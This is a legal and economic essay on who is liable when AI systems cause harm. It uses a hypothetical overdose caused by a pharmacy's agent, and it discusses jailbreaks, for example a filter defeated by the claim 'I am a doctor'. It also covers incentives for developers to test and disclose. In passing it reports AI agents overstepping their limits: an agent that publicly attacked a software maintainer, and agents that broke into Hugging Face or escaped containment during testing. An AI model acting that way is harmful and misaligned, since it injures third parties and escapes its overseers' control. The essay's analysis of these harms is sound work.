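American federal courts are stricter with claimants when electronic records are missing. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to keep them from the other side. The rule also covers only records that existed and that the party should have preserved for a lawsuit, so it does not help a claimant who complains that the developer never ran the test.

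Developers may have good reasons to delete conversations, since users ask them to and privacy law may require it. Those reasons rarely apply to old model weights, system prompts or test results. If a developer deletes these after learning that someone has been hurt, a court has much more reason to suspect that the deleted records would have helped the claimant.

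## Who answers when several parties share control?

Several companies may each hold part of the record of what produced a harmful output, such as the model's weights, the system prompt or the conversation. Each may also have had some power to prevent the harm, so a court has to decide which of them should pay, and how much.

### One overdose, five parties

Suppose an online pharmacy offers an AI agent that orders medicines and sends reminders to take them. A father asks it to order something for his daughter's fever and to remind him when to give it. The agent orders an adult painkiller and sends reminders with the adult dose. He follows them for two days, and the overdose damages the girl's liver.

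A data supplier's software stripped the words "adults only" from some dosage tables it had collected from the web. A developer trained a general-purpose model on those tables, taught it to ask a patient's age before naming a dose, and published the weights. A small software firm then fine-tuned the model to give pharmacy customers brief answers. After that, the model rarely asked about age. The pharmacy built its agent on that version.

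| Party | Could it have prevented the overdose? | Did it know enough to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Perhaps, by keeping the headings, though the model also learned about doses elsewhere | Did not know what anyone would build with the pages |
| Developer | Perhaps, with safety training that survived fine-tuning better | Knew that fine-tuning can weaken safety training, but not that anyone was using the model to sell medicine |
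| Fine-tuner | Yes, by repeating the developer's published safety tests | Knew customers would ask about medicines, but never checked whether the model still asked about age |
| Pharmacy | Yes, by checking each dose against a published table | Had the girl's date of birth on file and two complaints about wrong doses |
| Father | Yes, by reading the packet | Had no reason to think the agent had ignored her age |

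The case against the pharmacy is the strongest because it had an easy fix and enough information to see that it needed one. Further up the chain, the party with the power to prevent the harm didn't always have the knowledge to do so. The developer understood how the safeguard might fail, but the pharmacy knew who would get hurt if it did. A developer can therefore help by warning its users about the weakness and giving them a test for it, even if it can do nothing else after release. If it knew about the weakness and didn't tell them, it should bear more of the blame.

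Data suppliers usually have the weakest control. The supplier in the Getty case, a German non-profit called LAION, published 5.85 billion web links with captions, but not the pictures. Developers had to download the pictures and could filter them before training a model.

The developer's position would be different if it had hosted the model and let the software firm customise it there. The developer could then have tested the altered version, filtered its answers and suspended the service after the first complaint. Its control would have lasted until the day of the overdose. It still might not have known about the problem, since customers would probably have complained to the pharmacy.

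### Who released Stable Diffusion?

In the Getty case, the High Court had to decide which of several collaborators had released the first version of Stable Diffusion (v1.x). CompVis, a research group at a Munich university, trained it with computing power from Stability AI. On 22 August 2022, CompVis published the code and weights on its Hugging Face and GitHub pages. Stability announced the "public release" the same day, linked to those pages, and offered v1.4 through its DreamStudio website.

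Getty argued that Stability was also responsible for the CompVis release. It cited Stability's admission that it had "launched" Stable Diffusion, and emails in which Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, called the model "our cutting edge open image model". The judge thought collaborators would naturally talk this way. The licence listed two researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, and other contributors as the copyright owners, and the CompVis page included thanks to Stability for "a generous compute donation". Rombach was working for Stability by that November, when it released version 2.0, named itself on the licence and sent people to "our GitHub".

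The judge held that Stability's links only told people where to find the model. It was therefore not directly liable for copies from the CompVis pages, although Stability accepted that it had made the same version available through its own services. If two people had received the same watermark from the same weights, one through DreamStudio and one on a home computer, Getty could have held Stability responsible only for the first.

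A company that funds an open-weight model and lets someone else publish it may still be liable. Getty did not test this, because it had expressly given up any claim that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis. Paying for or procuring an infringement does not make a company the direct infringer, but it can make the company an accessory. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that an accessory must know the essential facts that make the act wrongful, even if the infringer need not. To show that Stability had this knowledge, Getty could have pointed to the Stability employee who reported watermarks in July 2022, a month before the release, though it is uncertain whether that would have been enough.

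Getty also lost its copyright claim over v1.x because of this finding. That claim depended on people downloading the model in the UK, and they could download this version only from the CompVis pages.

Two weeks before the release, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, warned in a group chat that people might use the open model to make "horrible things" that Stability's own service would have filtered out. He suggested giving the academic model a different name, because the difference would be hard to explain if both had the same one. The collaborators kept the name. CompVis did warn users that the weights were "research artifacts" and advised against putting them into products without additional safety measures. That warning would count against a business that ignored it, but it did not protect parties like Getty that had never chosen to use the model.

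### When does misuse break the chain?

The father used the pharmacy's agent as intended. Suppose instead that a man tells the agent he is a doctor, asks how much of a drug would be fatal, and uses the answer to poison his wife. His decision will usually break the chain of causation between the agent's answer and her death, just as a decision to stab someone usually breaks the chain between the making of the knife and the injury.

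Older cases help explain why the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce makes an exception for misuse that the developer should have stopped. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left his customer's front door unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief took her jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because keeping thieves out was the reason for locking the door. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), police officers knew that a prisoner might kill himself but left open a hatch in his cell door, which he used to hang himself. The House of Lords held that his deliberate act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to guard against exactly that. But it held him equally responsible and halved the damages.

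By the same reasoning, a developer whose filter is supposed to stop poisoners cannot excuse the filter's failure by blaming the poisoner. That doesn't make the developer liable for every successful jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. Hilbert would keep the company liable if the safeguards the user got round were inadequate. A filter that fails when someone types "I am a doctor" resembles the unlocked door, while one that fails only after weeks of expert work resembles a locked door that a burglar has forced. If the expert then publishes the method and the developer ignores it for months, the developer's excuse gets weaker.

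The developer may still owe no duty to the poisoner's wife. The decorator had a contract with his customer, and the police had custody of the prisoner, but the developer has no relationship with her. The purpose of a safeguard can explain why misuse does not break the chain of causation, but it cannot by itself create a duty to protect her.

When nobody misuses the system, the taskforce is much more willing to hold a developer or deployer liable. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* explains that whether an autonomous act was foreseeable depends on the AI's capabilities, limitations and autonomy, and on how closely someone supervised it or should have. All of these factors count against a pharmacy that let an agent set children's doses without anyone checking them.

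### When someone alters the model

The developer will probably say that its model asked about age until the software firm changed it. American courts have heard similar arguments about machines. In *Robinson v Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the factory had substantially modified the machine. But in *Liriano v Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a safety device.

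Other courts ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the modification. This test is harsh on open-weight developers, since they know that people routinely strip out safety training. Courts would be fairer if they also asked whether a practical design would have resisted the change. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may achieve this, but a medical model needs to know about medicines to be useful.

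European law moves some responsibility to whoever modifies a product or AI system. Under the new product liability directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too, but is not liable for a defect in a part the modification did not affect. The EU's AI Act similarly imposes a provider's obligations on anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system.

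The amount of retraining is a poor measure of whether a modification is substantial, because a few examples can undo a safeguard while thousands of others change only the model's tone. Comparing the model's behaviour before and after the modification would be a better test. If the original model asked about age in 98 of 100 conversations and the altered one in only 11, the software firm made a substantial modification, even though it only wanted shorter answers.

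### Who pays, and who gets it back?

An injured person does not always have to work out which company was at fault. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, whose AI diagnostic tool has a defect that harms a patient. The Trust has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, so it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, even if it took every reasonable step. It pays the patient and can then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

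The Act allows this only if the developer is also liable to the patient for the same damage. If the developer owed the patient no duty of care, the Trust has to rely on its contract with the developer or bear the loss. If both are liable, the court decides what share is just and equitable, considering each one's responsibility for the damage.

Suppose the pharmacy and the software firm are both liable for the girl's injury, and a court values her claim at £500,000. She can recover the full amount from either of them. If the pharmacy pays her and the court assigns it 70% of the responsibility, the pharmacy can recover the remaining 30%, or £150,000, from the software firm. If the firm is bankrupt, the pharmacy, not the girl, bears that loss.

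Businesses can agree in advance to divide liability differently. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects businesses in the supply chain to allocate liability mainly by contract, through promises about quality, agreements to cover each other's losses, and limits or exclusions. These terms may matter most when the loss is purely financial. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) asks who should bear such a loss when a retailer relies on AI: the retailer, the supplier of the application or the developer of the underlying model.

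A&O Shearman describes the firms between developers and customers as a "squeezed middle". For example, an application supplier might accept liability of up to £1 million to each customer but buy its model from a developer that caps its own liability at £20,000. If a fault in the model costs a customer £300,000, the supplier may have to pay all of it and can recover only £20,000 from the developer. A supplier that downloaded free weights might recover nothing, because open-weight licences commonly disclaim all liability.

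Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other losses its negligence causes only if the term is reasonable. A contract between the pharmacy and its supplier also cannot take away the girl's rights, since she never agreed to it.

### Three ways to divide responsibility

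Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, a company that controls how its driver works is usually liable for the driver's careless accidents, while a customer who hires an independent courier usually is not. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns against simply applying this control test to AI, because an operator such as the pharmacy could then reduce its liability by giving up control, for example by leaving out checks.

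Kolt would instead look at each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Ability depends on things like access to safety test results and the power to change the agent. He also finds a more useful rule elsewhere in agency law, that a principal is liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. This rule fits the overdose well, because the software firm was careless in training the model and the pharmacy was careless in selecting and supervising it. The resources criterion is less convincing. The developer may be much richer than the pharmacy, which makes it a good source of compensation but does not show that it should have prevented this overdose.

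*Acting with AI* divides fault according to how the person and the agent were working together when things went wrong. A court would start with the log of the agent's actions and ask whether the person had set a goal, whether the logged steps led from that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent had permission for the act, and whether it did something high-risk without asking for confirmation.

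In one of the paper's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had chosen the goal but not the means, so under the paper's account, responsibility would fall mainly on the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without approval. If he had knowingly given it authority to sign contracts, he would share that responsibility.

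The father likewise chose a goal, and the agent chose the wrong medicine. But with the reminders, the agent gave instructions and the father carried them out. By the paper's reasoning, a professional in that position should question the advice, provided the system was open about its uncertainty. A parent following a confident reminder from a pharmacy deserves more leniency. This divides fault sensibly between the father and the companies, but it offers little guidance on how to divide it among the companies. The log would show what the agent did at the pharmacy, but not that the software firm had skipped a safety test months earlier.

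The paper treats an agent that replaces the user's goal with one of its own as being on a "frolic", the legal term for an employee's departure from work to pursue private business. An employer is not liable for a frolic, so the user would not be liable either. Under the paper's proposal, the developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design. The analogy supports only the conclusion that the user is not liable, and the developer's liability has to come from product law.

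Hilbert's proposal separates the choice of a training objective, training, deployment, use, and care after deployment. He considers what each party knew or should have known and how specifically its choices were directed at the output. On this view, the software firm is more responsible than the developer because it trained the model specifically to give short answers about medicines. The pharmacy is responsible for deploying the agent without a dose check and for ignoring two complaints.

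Hilbert admits that it is hard to prove each party's share. He suggests borrowing from American pollution law, where companies that contributed to a contaminated site have to show that they should not pay for its cleanup. Under a similar rule, the girl's family would not have to reconstruct the work of four companies. His focus on intention is less helpful. He counts leaving out a safeguard as a deliberate choice, but the pharmacy may never have thought about a dose check. It is at fault because it should have thought about one, which is an ordinary negligence argument.

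The three proposals work better together. *Acting with AI* is most useful for deciding whether the user shares the blame, while Hilbert's stages and Kolt's question about who could have prevented the harm help divide the rest.

### Can user control and developer foresight fail together?

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that the law can generally find someone responsible if either the user controls the output or the developer can foresee the harm. They think modern agents weaken both control and foreseeability, because their behaviour varies by chance, changes with the conversation and adapts to new tasks. Sometimes nobody would then be liable. At other times the blame would fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a driver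 who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash in a Tesla running on Autopilot.

They also worry about companies that profit from an agent without being responsible for it, such as an employer whose hiring agent gradually starts to discriminate. But they acknowledge that American law can hold employers liable for a hiring tool's discriminatory effects even if another company built it. In the overdose case, the father had little control and the developer could not foresee this particular use, but the pharmacy had both control and foresight. This suggests a broader reply, that an account that considers only users and developers leaves out the party that is often best placed to act.

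Their argument is stronger when no business stands between the developer and the person running the model. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and had not read the post. The operator did not choose the words, and the model's developer could hardly have predicted them. Still, the operator could have required approval before the agent published anything, and a developer can expect that an agent with a blog will eventually post something false or abusive.

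Requiring a user's approval does not help if the user cannot recognise the danger. Mukherjee and Chang describe someone with no programming expertise who uses AI-written code without noticing its security flaws. This user can decline to run the code but has no practical way to tell whether it is safe. If the developer could not have found the flaw with reasonable testing either, both control and foresight are missing, and a rule that requires either one for liability leaves the loss with whoever the flaw harms.

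## Does liability based on control reward developers for not looking?

A developer may be unaware of a flaw because reasonable testing would not have found it, or because it chose not to test. When a test finds dangerous behaviour, the developer learns of the problem and can often fix it, and a claimant can use both facts in court. If the law punishes only developers that knew about a fault and could have fixed it, the cheapest policy for a developer may be not to test.

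Companies in other industries already get similar advice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes guidance from the legal website FindLaw, which warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may create evidence against the company. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v Ford* (1981). A Ford Pinto caught fire when another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford might have lost without those tests, but they helped show that it had knowingly accepted the danger.

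### What is a test worth to the developer?

Suppose a developer can test a new model for a particular fault. The test costs $1 million, and there is a 30% chance that the model has the fault. If it does, releasing the model unchanged will cause $20 million of harm. A fix costs $4 million, and the developer can make it only once the test has located the problem. The expected cost of testing, and of fixing the fault if it is there, is

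$1 million + 0.3 × $4 million = $2.2 million.

The expected harm from releasing the model untested is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, so a reasonable developer would run the test. A developer that cares only about money will compare what each choice costs it under the law.

| Rule | Expected cost if it does not test | Expected cost if it tests and fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for faults it knew about | $0 | $2.2 million |
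| Liable for faults it should have known about | $6 million | $2.2 million |
| Strict liability | $6 million | $2.2 million |
| Strict liability, but it pays for only a quarter of the harm | $1.5 million | $2.2 million |

If the developer is liable only for faults it knows about, it pays nothing for those it never discovers, and the victims bear the $6 million loss. A constructive knowledge standard, which also covers faults the developer should have known about, corrects this if the court finds that a reasonable developer would have run the test. Strict liability makes testing worthwhile without the court having to decide whether a reasonable developer would have run it.

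The last row matters because many victims never receive compensation. The economist Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists two reasons why liability may deter too little: a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, and it may never face a claim. If the developer expects to pay for only a fraction q of the harm, testing saves it money only when

q × $6 million > $2.2 million,

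which means that q must exceed about 37%.

A developer that expects to pay for 25% of the harm would still fix a fault it knew about, because the fix costs $4 million and the claims would cost $5 million. But it would not test for the fault, because testing and fixing any fault found costs $2.2 million on average, while not testing costs $1.5 million. The same is true whenever q is between 20% and 37%. An outside researcher who ran the test and reported the result could therefore prevent a lot of harm.

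Courts could in principle make up for missing claims by multiplying damages. If victims recover only a quarter of what they lose, quadrupling each award brings the developer's expected liability back to $6 million. But a court rarely knows how many victims never sued, and multiplied damages add no deterrence for a company that the original damages would already bankrupt.

Developers also have commercial reasons to test, since customers may stop using a product they find unsafe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) surveys research on these incentives. Companies tend to take less care when customers cannot see how safe a product is, though concern for reputation can partly make up for this. The evidence on liability is mixed, and some studies found that increasing it had little or no effect on product safety. The invented figures therefore show which way each rule pushes a developer,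 but not how strongly.

### Learning about risk and disclosing it

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) studies how liability rules affect what companies choose to learn. It concludes that strict liability leads companies to learn as much as is worthwhile for society, according to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). A company that pays for all the harm it causes also gets the full benefit of avoiding it. Under a negligence rule, the result depends on whether courts consider only the precautions a company took or also its decision not to find out more.

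A negligence rule can even encourage companies to gather too much information. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 paper that a company that takes the required care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Information that helps it meet the standard can therefore be worth more to the company than to society.

Insurance complicates both results. A developer with full cover passes the cost of accidents to its insurer. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that a company that investigates its risks may find they are worse than average and have to pay a higher premium, while an uninformed company can buy cover at the average price. A company that dislikes uncertainty may then prefer not to know, even if the information is free. Insurers can weaken this incentive by raising premiums after claims. They could also refuse to cover developers that skip basic tests.

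Even a developer that tests may hide the results. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models what happens when the law forbids this. In the model, a company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good results and keeps bad ones to itself. Buyers become suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. If disclosure is compulsory, the company cannot hide a bad result, so it gains less from testing.

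Suppose a developer earns $10 million if customers learn that its model is safe, $3 million if they learn that it is dangerous and $6 million if they learn nothing. The two test results are equally likely. If the developer has to publish the result, testing earns it $6.5 million on average, $0.5 million more than not testing. If it can hide a bad result, testing earns it $8 million on average, $2 million more than not testing. A test costing $1 million is therefore profitable only if the developer can hide a bad result.

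Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public, because compulsory disclosure makes better use of information but leads companies to gather less of it. The same is true under negligence, since the companies in their model take due care and so never pay damages. Under strict liability, it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory, because customers know they will receive full compensation for any injury and so do not need to know the risk.

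That last result does not apply well to AI, because many victims never receive full compensation and some are not customers. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's cybersecurity test, and warning ChatGPT's users about delusions would not necessarily have protected Suzanne Adams from her son.

Compulsory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could also make companies gather the right information. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A regulator that wrote a list of compulsory chatbot tests in 2024 might have left out sycophancy.

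Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, considers harm that nobody could have known about until some customers had suffered it. Strict liability for such harm can make sellers test too much in secret, so that they can withdraw or repair a product before the public notices. It can also make them test too little, for fear that a whistleblower will leak a bad result. Lee argues that immunity for unknowable harm would remove both distortions. But a developer could then describe any harm it never looked for as unknowable, so a court would have to be strict about what qualifies.

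### How Prodigy became liable for moderating

American courts faced a similar problem in the early days of the internet. CompuServe, an online service, carried a newsletter about journalists that an outside firm wrote and uploaded without CompuServe reviewing it. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over statements in it. In *Cubby v CompuServe* (1991), a federal court ruled for CompuServe. It compared the company to a bookshop, which is liable for selling defamatory material only if it knows or has reason to know of the defamation.

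CompuServe's rival Prodigy advertised a family-friendly service. It published content guidelines, used software to screen for offensive language and appointed people to enforce the rules on its bulletin boards. In 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, with the same responsibility as a newspaper. Prodigy was worse off than CompuServe because it had tried to keep offensive messages off its service.

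Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law also protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith, so the service can moderate without becoming responsible for everything its moderators miss.

Congress protected online services that screen content, but courts have read Section 230 to give much the same protection to services that ignore complaints. In *Zeran v America Online* (1997), someone posted fake advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained to AOL, but a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even after receiving notice. The court feared that liability based on notice would make services delete whatever anyone complained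 about and discourage them from screening messages themselves.

Section 230 probably does not protect a developer from claims about its own model's words, since nobody else provided them. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, adds that Section 230 does not shield software in general. Legislators could write a similar law for AI under which adding a guardrail does not by itself make a developer responsible for what the guardrail misses, but the developer remains liable for faults it knew or should have known about.

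English defamation law may give developers a reason to give up control of their models. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes a suggestion in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement that a developer that only licensed its model to another business might count as the publisher of a defamatory output if it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication. Unlike Prodigy, a developer could not avoid this liability by abandoning its filters, because liability would depend on whether it could intervene. But it could avoid liability by giving up that ability, for example by handing over the weights instead of hosting the model.

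### Can a safety update create a duty?

The taskforce's view that issuing safety updates can support a duty of care raises a similar problem. A&O Shearman sees "an obvious risk of perverse incentives" because a developer might avoid fixing its product so as not to take on responsibility for it.

*Tulip Trading*, the cryptocurrency case behind this view, gives it only limited support. The Court of Appeal decided only that a claim for breach of fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty like those a trustee owes) should go to trial, but it never did.

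A&O Shearman expects other risks to outweigh the perverse incentive. A court may still find that the developer owed a duty, and failing to update the product could breach it. More people are also likely to suffer harm and sue if the product isn't updated.

This reply is convincing for some developers but not others. Suppose a fault will cause $10 million of harm and an update would halve it. A company that sells a chatbot to the public thinks there is an 80% chance that a court will find it had a duty if it doesn't update, and a 95% chance if it does. If it has to pay for the remaining harm whenever a court finds a duty, the update lowers its expected liability from $8 million to $4.75 million, so it should update. For a small developer that gives its model away, the same chances might be 10% and 60%. The update would then raise its expected liability from $1 million to $3 million, even though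 it prevents half the harm.

Courts could avoid this result by limiting the duty that comes from an update. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a public board repaired a broken sea wall so badly that a farm stayed flooded for about six months instead of two weeks. The House of Lords held that the board was not liable, because it had no duty to repair the wall and had not made the flooding worse. By analogy, a developer that owed no duty before it issued an update should be liable if it carelessly introduced a new danger, but not just because the update fixed only part of the problem.

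### Is Europe about to punish disclosure?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for more information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds that either company broke the AI Act, it can fine that company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

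Keeping quiet about an incident is also risky, though other developers might conclude that the two companies should have done so. A victim may trace the attack, or an employee may report it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, so hiding one can break the law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also includes incidents that the company allegedly did not disclose.

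The agents did the damage during the tests, so the Commission would probably focus on whether the companies ran those tests safely. A penalty for poor isolation would give developers a reason to isolate their next test better, but they would have a reason not to test if they could be penalised because a safe test revealed a dangerous ability.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents at all. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. A broad research exemption would make developers freer to investigate their models, but it would also expose outsiders to careless experiments on unreleased models.

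If the Commission imposes fines, it could reduce them for a company that promptly reported its own failure. European data protection law already requires regulators to consider, when setting a fine, whether the company notified them of its breach. A reduction would preserve a reason to disclose without excusing the failure.

### Six ways to make looking pay

Lawmakers and courts have several ways to encourage testing, and a developer could exploit each of them.

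| Remedy | What it protects | How a developer could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive knowledge | People harmed by faults that reasonable testing would have found | Run only the tests that courts expect |
| Protection for test records | Candid testing and discussion | Label ordinary business records as safety tests |
| Conditional safe harbour | Developers or outside testers who meet set conditions | Meet the conditions on paper only |
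| Compulsory incident reporting | The ability of regulators and other developers to learn from failures | Avoid discovering incidents, or define them narrowly |
| Credit for prompt repair | The decision to fix a fault and admit it | Report trivial faults to build up a good record |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who reveal hidden dangers | Tell fewer employees about the results |

#### Constructive knowledge

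Asbestos manufacturers could not escape liability by failing to investigate their products. *Operational Agency* cites *Borel v Fibreboard* (1973), in which an insulation worker developed fatal diseases after decades of exposure to asbestos. There was evidence that none of the manufacturers had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturers were responsible for knowing what an expert would know about their products, which meant they had a duty to test them.

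For AI models, the hard part is deciding which tests a reasonable developer would run, because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. Courts will probably start with the tests that other developers use. That gives a developer good reason to run those tests, but little legal reason to invent better ones.

A claimant may not need to rely on constructive knowledge if the developer was wilfully blind. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) defines wilful blindness as being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as knowing that it was infringing a patent.

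The paper suggests looking for a very cheap and reliable check that the developer chose not to run. The developer in the testing example would probably escape liability by this standard, because a 30% chance of a fault is not high and $1 million is not a trivial cost. It could still be liable under a rule that covers faults it should have known about.

#### Protecting records

In 1993 Oregon passed a law that kept companies' environmental audits out of court, and many other states followed. Some also gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed. In a 2008 study of a federal self-reporting programme, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had this immunity, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. Protection therefore seems to encourage reporting most when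 companies also think they might get caught.

This evidence supports rewarding disclosure, but it does not show that keeping records secret improves safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident, and companies bury technical findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Other companies then cannot learn from the incident.

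American patient safety law is a better template. Under a 2005 statute, hospitals can share confidential analyses of medical errors with specialist organisations, but patients' ordinary medical records remain available as evidence. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' frank discussion of why a model failed, while still letting claimants obtain conversation logs, raw test results and old model versions. A family would need those records to replay a conversation that harmed their child.

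#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects someone from liability if they meet certain conditions. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers this protection when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documents about the model and explain its known failures to professional users. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

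Under the bill, a developer would also have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new type of failure. But a developer that never looked for new failures would have none to add. Congress could correct this by starting the 30-day period when a reasonable developer would have discovered the failure.

Other proposals would protect developers from some liability if they are certified. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) suggests capping the liability of certified developers, as the Price-Anderson Act does for American nuclear operators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* criticises blanket immunity for developers who meet a standard as a crude substitute for liability insurance. A certified developer would have little reason to look for dangers that the standard left out. A cap is less harmful than complete immunity because the developer still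 pays for harm up to the cap.

Hyperdimensional describes a more flexible version that protects developers who follow industry best practices. A company could still use a different method and accept the risk of being sued. This would leave room for better tests, but developers would need to keep the list of best practices up to date.

Some safe harbours protect outside researchers instead of developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting researchers from lawsuits, and from account suspension for legitimate testing, if they test in good faith, follow disclosed rules and responsibly report what they find. Researchers who misused sensitive information would lose this protection. Developers could promise much of it in their own terms without waiting for legislation.

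Immunity for outside researchers who test models looks like the safest kind to grant, because it does not reduce the developer's liability to anyone it harms. It also helps with developers that would fix a reported fault but would not pay to search for one. However, outside researchers can test only what the developer lets them use, so they may never see an unreleased model.

#### Incident reporting

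California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. As with the RISE Act, the deadline depends on discovery. American consumer product rules handle this better by treating a company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care.

Aviation offers a way to collect reports that people would otherwise be afraid to make. Since 1976, NASA has received confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, and removed identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly recommends a government database of anonymised AI incidents.

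Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI because there are few large developers. Readers of an anonymous report that hundreds of agents had escaped through a software server would have known it came from OpenAI as soon as Hugging Face described the attack. Confidential reporting should work better for near misses that no outsider has noticed.

#### Credit for prompt repair

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried directly rewarding companies for looking for their own violations. Under a 1995 policy, it can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it. The company may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

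Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in a 2004 study that companies mostly used the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-audit policy to report minor violations, such as missing paperwork. Toffel and Short later found that companies which reported themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance afterwards. These findings are compatible, since a company may start by reporting a paperwork fault and then become more careful. But they suggest giving credit for each repair separately. A developer that promptly fixed its model's tendency to bring up goblins should not get a lighter penalty for ignoring the model's dangerous medical advice.

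Credit for fixing a problem should also reduce penalties rather than compensation. If a developer repairs its chatbot the day after someone is hurt, a regulator has good reason to reduce the fine, but the injured person's medical bills are the same. American evidence law instead restricts the use of later fixes to prove fault.

#### Whistleblower protection

Employees can reveal what a developer would prefer to hide, which makes secrecy less attractive. But in Lee's model, a company that fears a leak may avoid producing that information in the first place. Whistleblower protection therefore works better alongside constructive knowledge, which also penalises a company for not knowing what it should have known.

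Whistleblower protection should also cover employees who report that the company refused to test. California's law protects certain staff who reasonably believe that their employer's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An engineer whose request for the $1 million test was refused might not qualify, because they have no dangerous result to report and the possible harm is far from catastrophic. But the rejected request could be the best evidence that the developer should have known about the fault.

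## Should liability depend on control at all?

Incentives to test help only with faults that a test can find. A developer may run every sensible test, release a model that still hurts someone, and object that making it pay would be unfair. The moral argument behind this objection is that people are responsible only for what they control. A developer does not control each output of its model, so on this view it is not responsible for outputs it could not have prevented.

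### Luck, blame and payment

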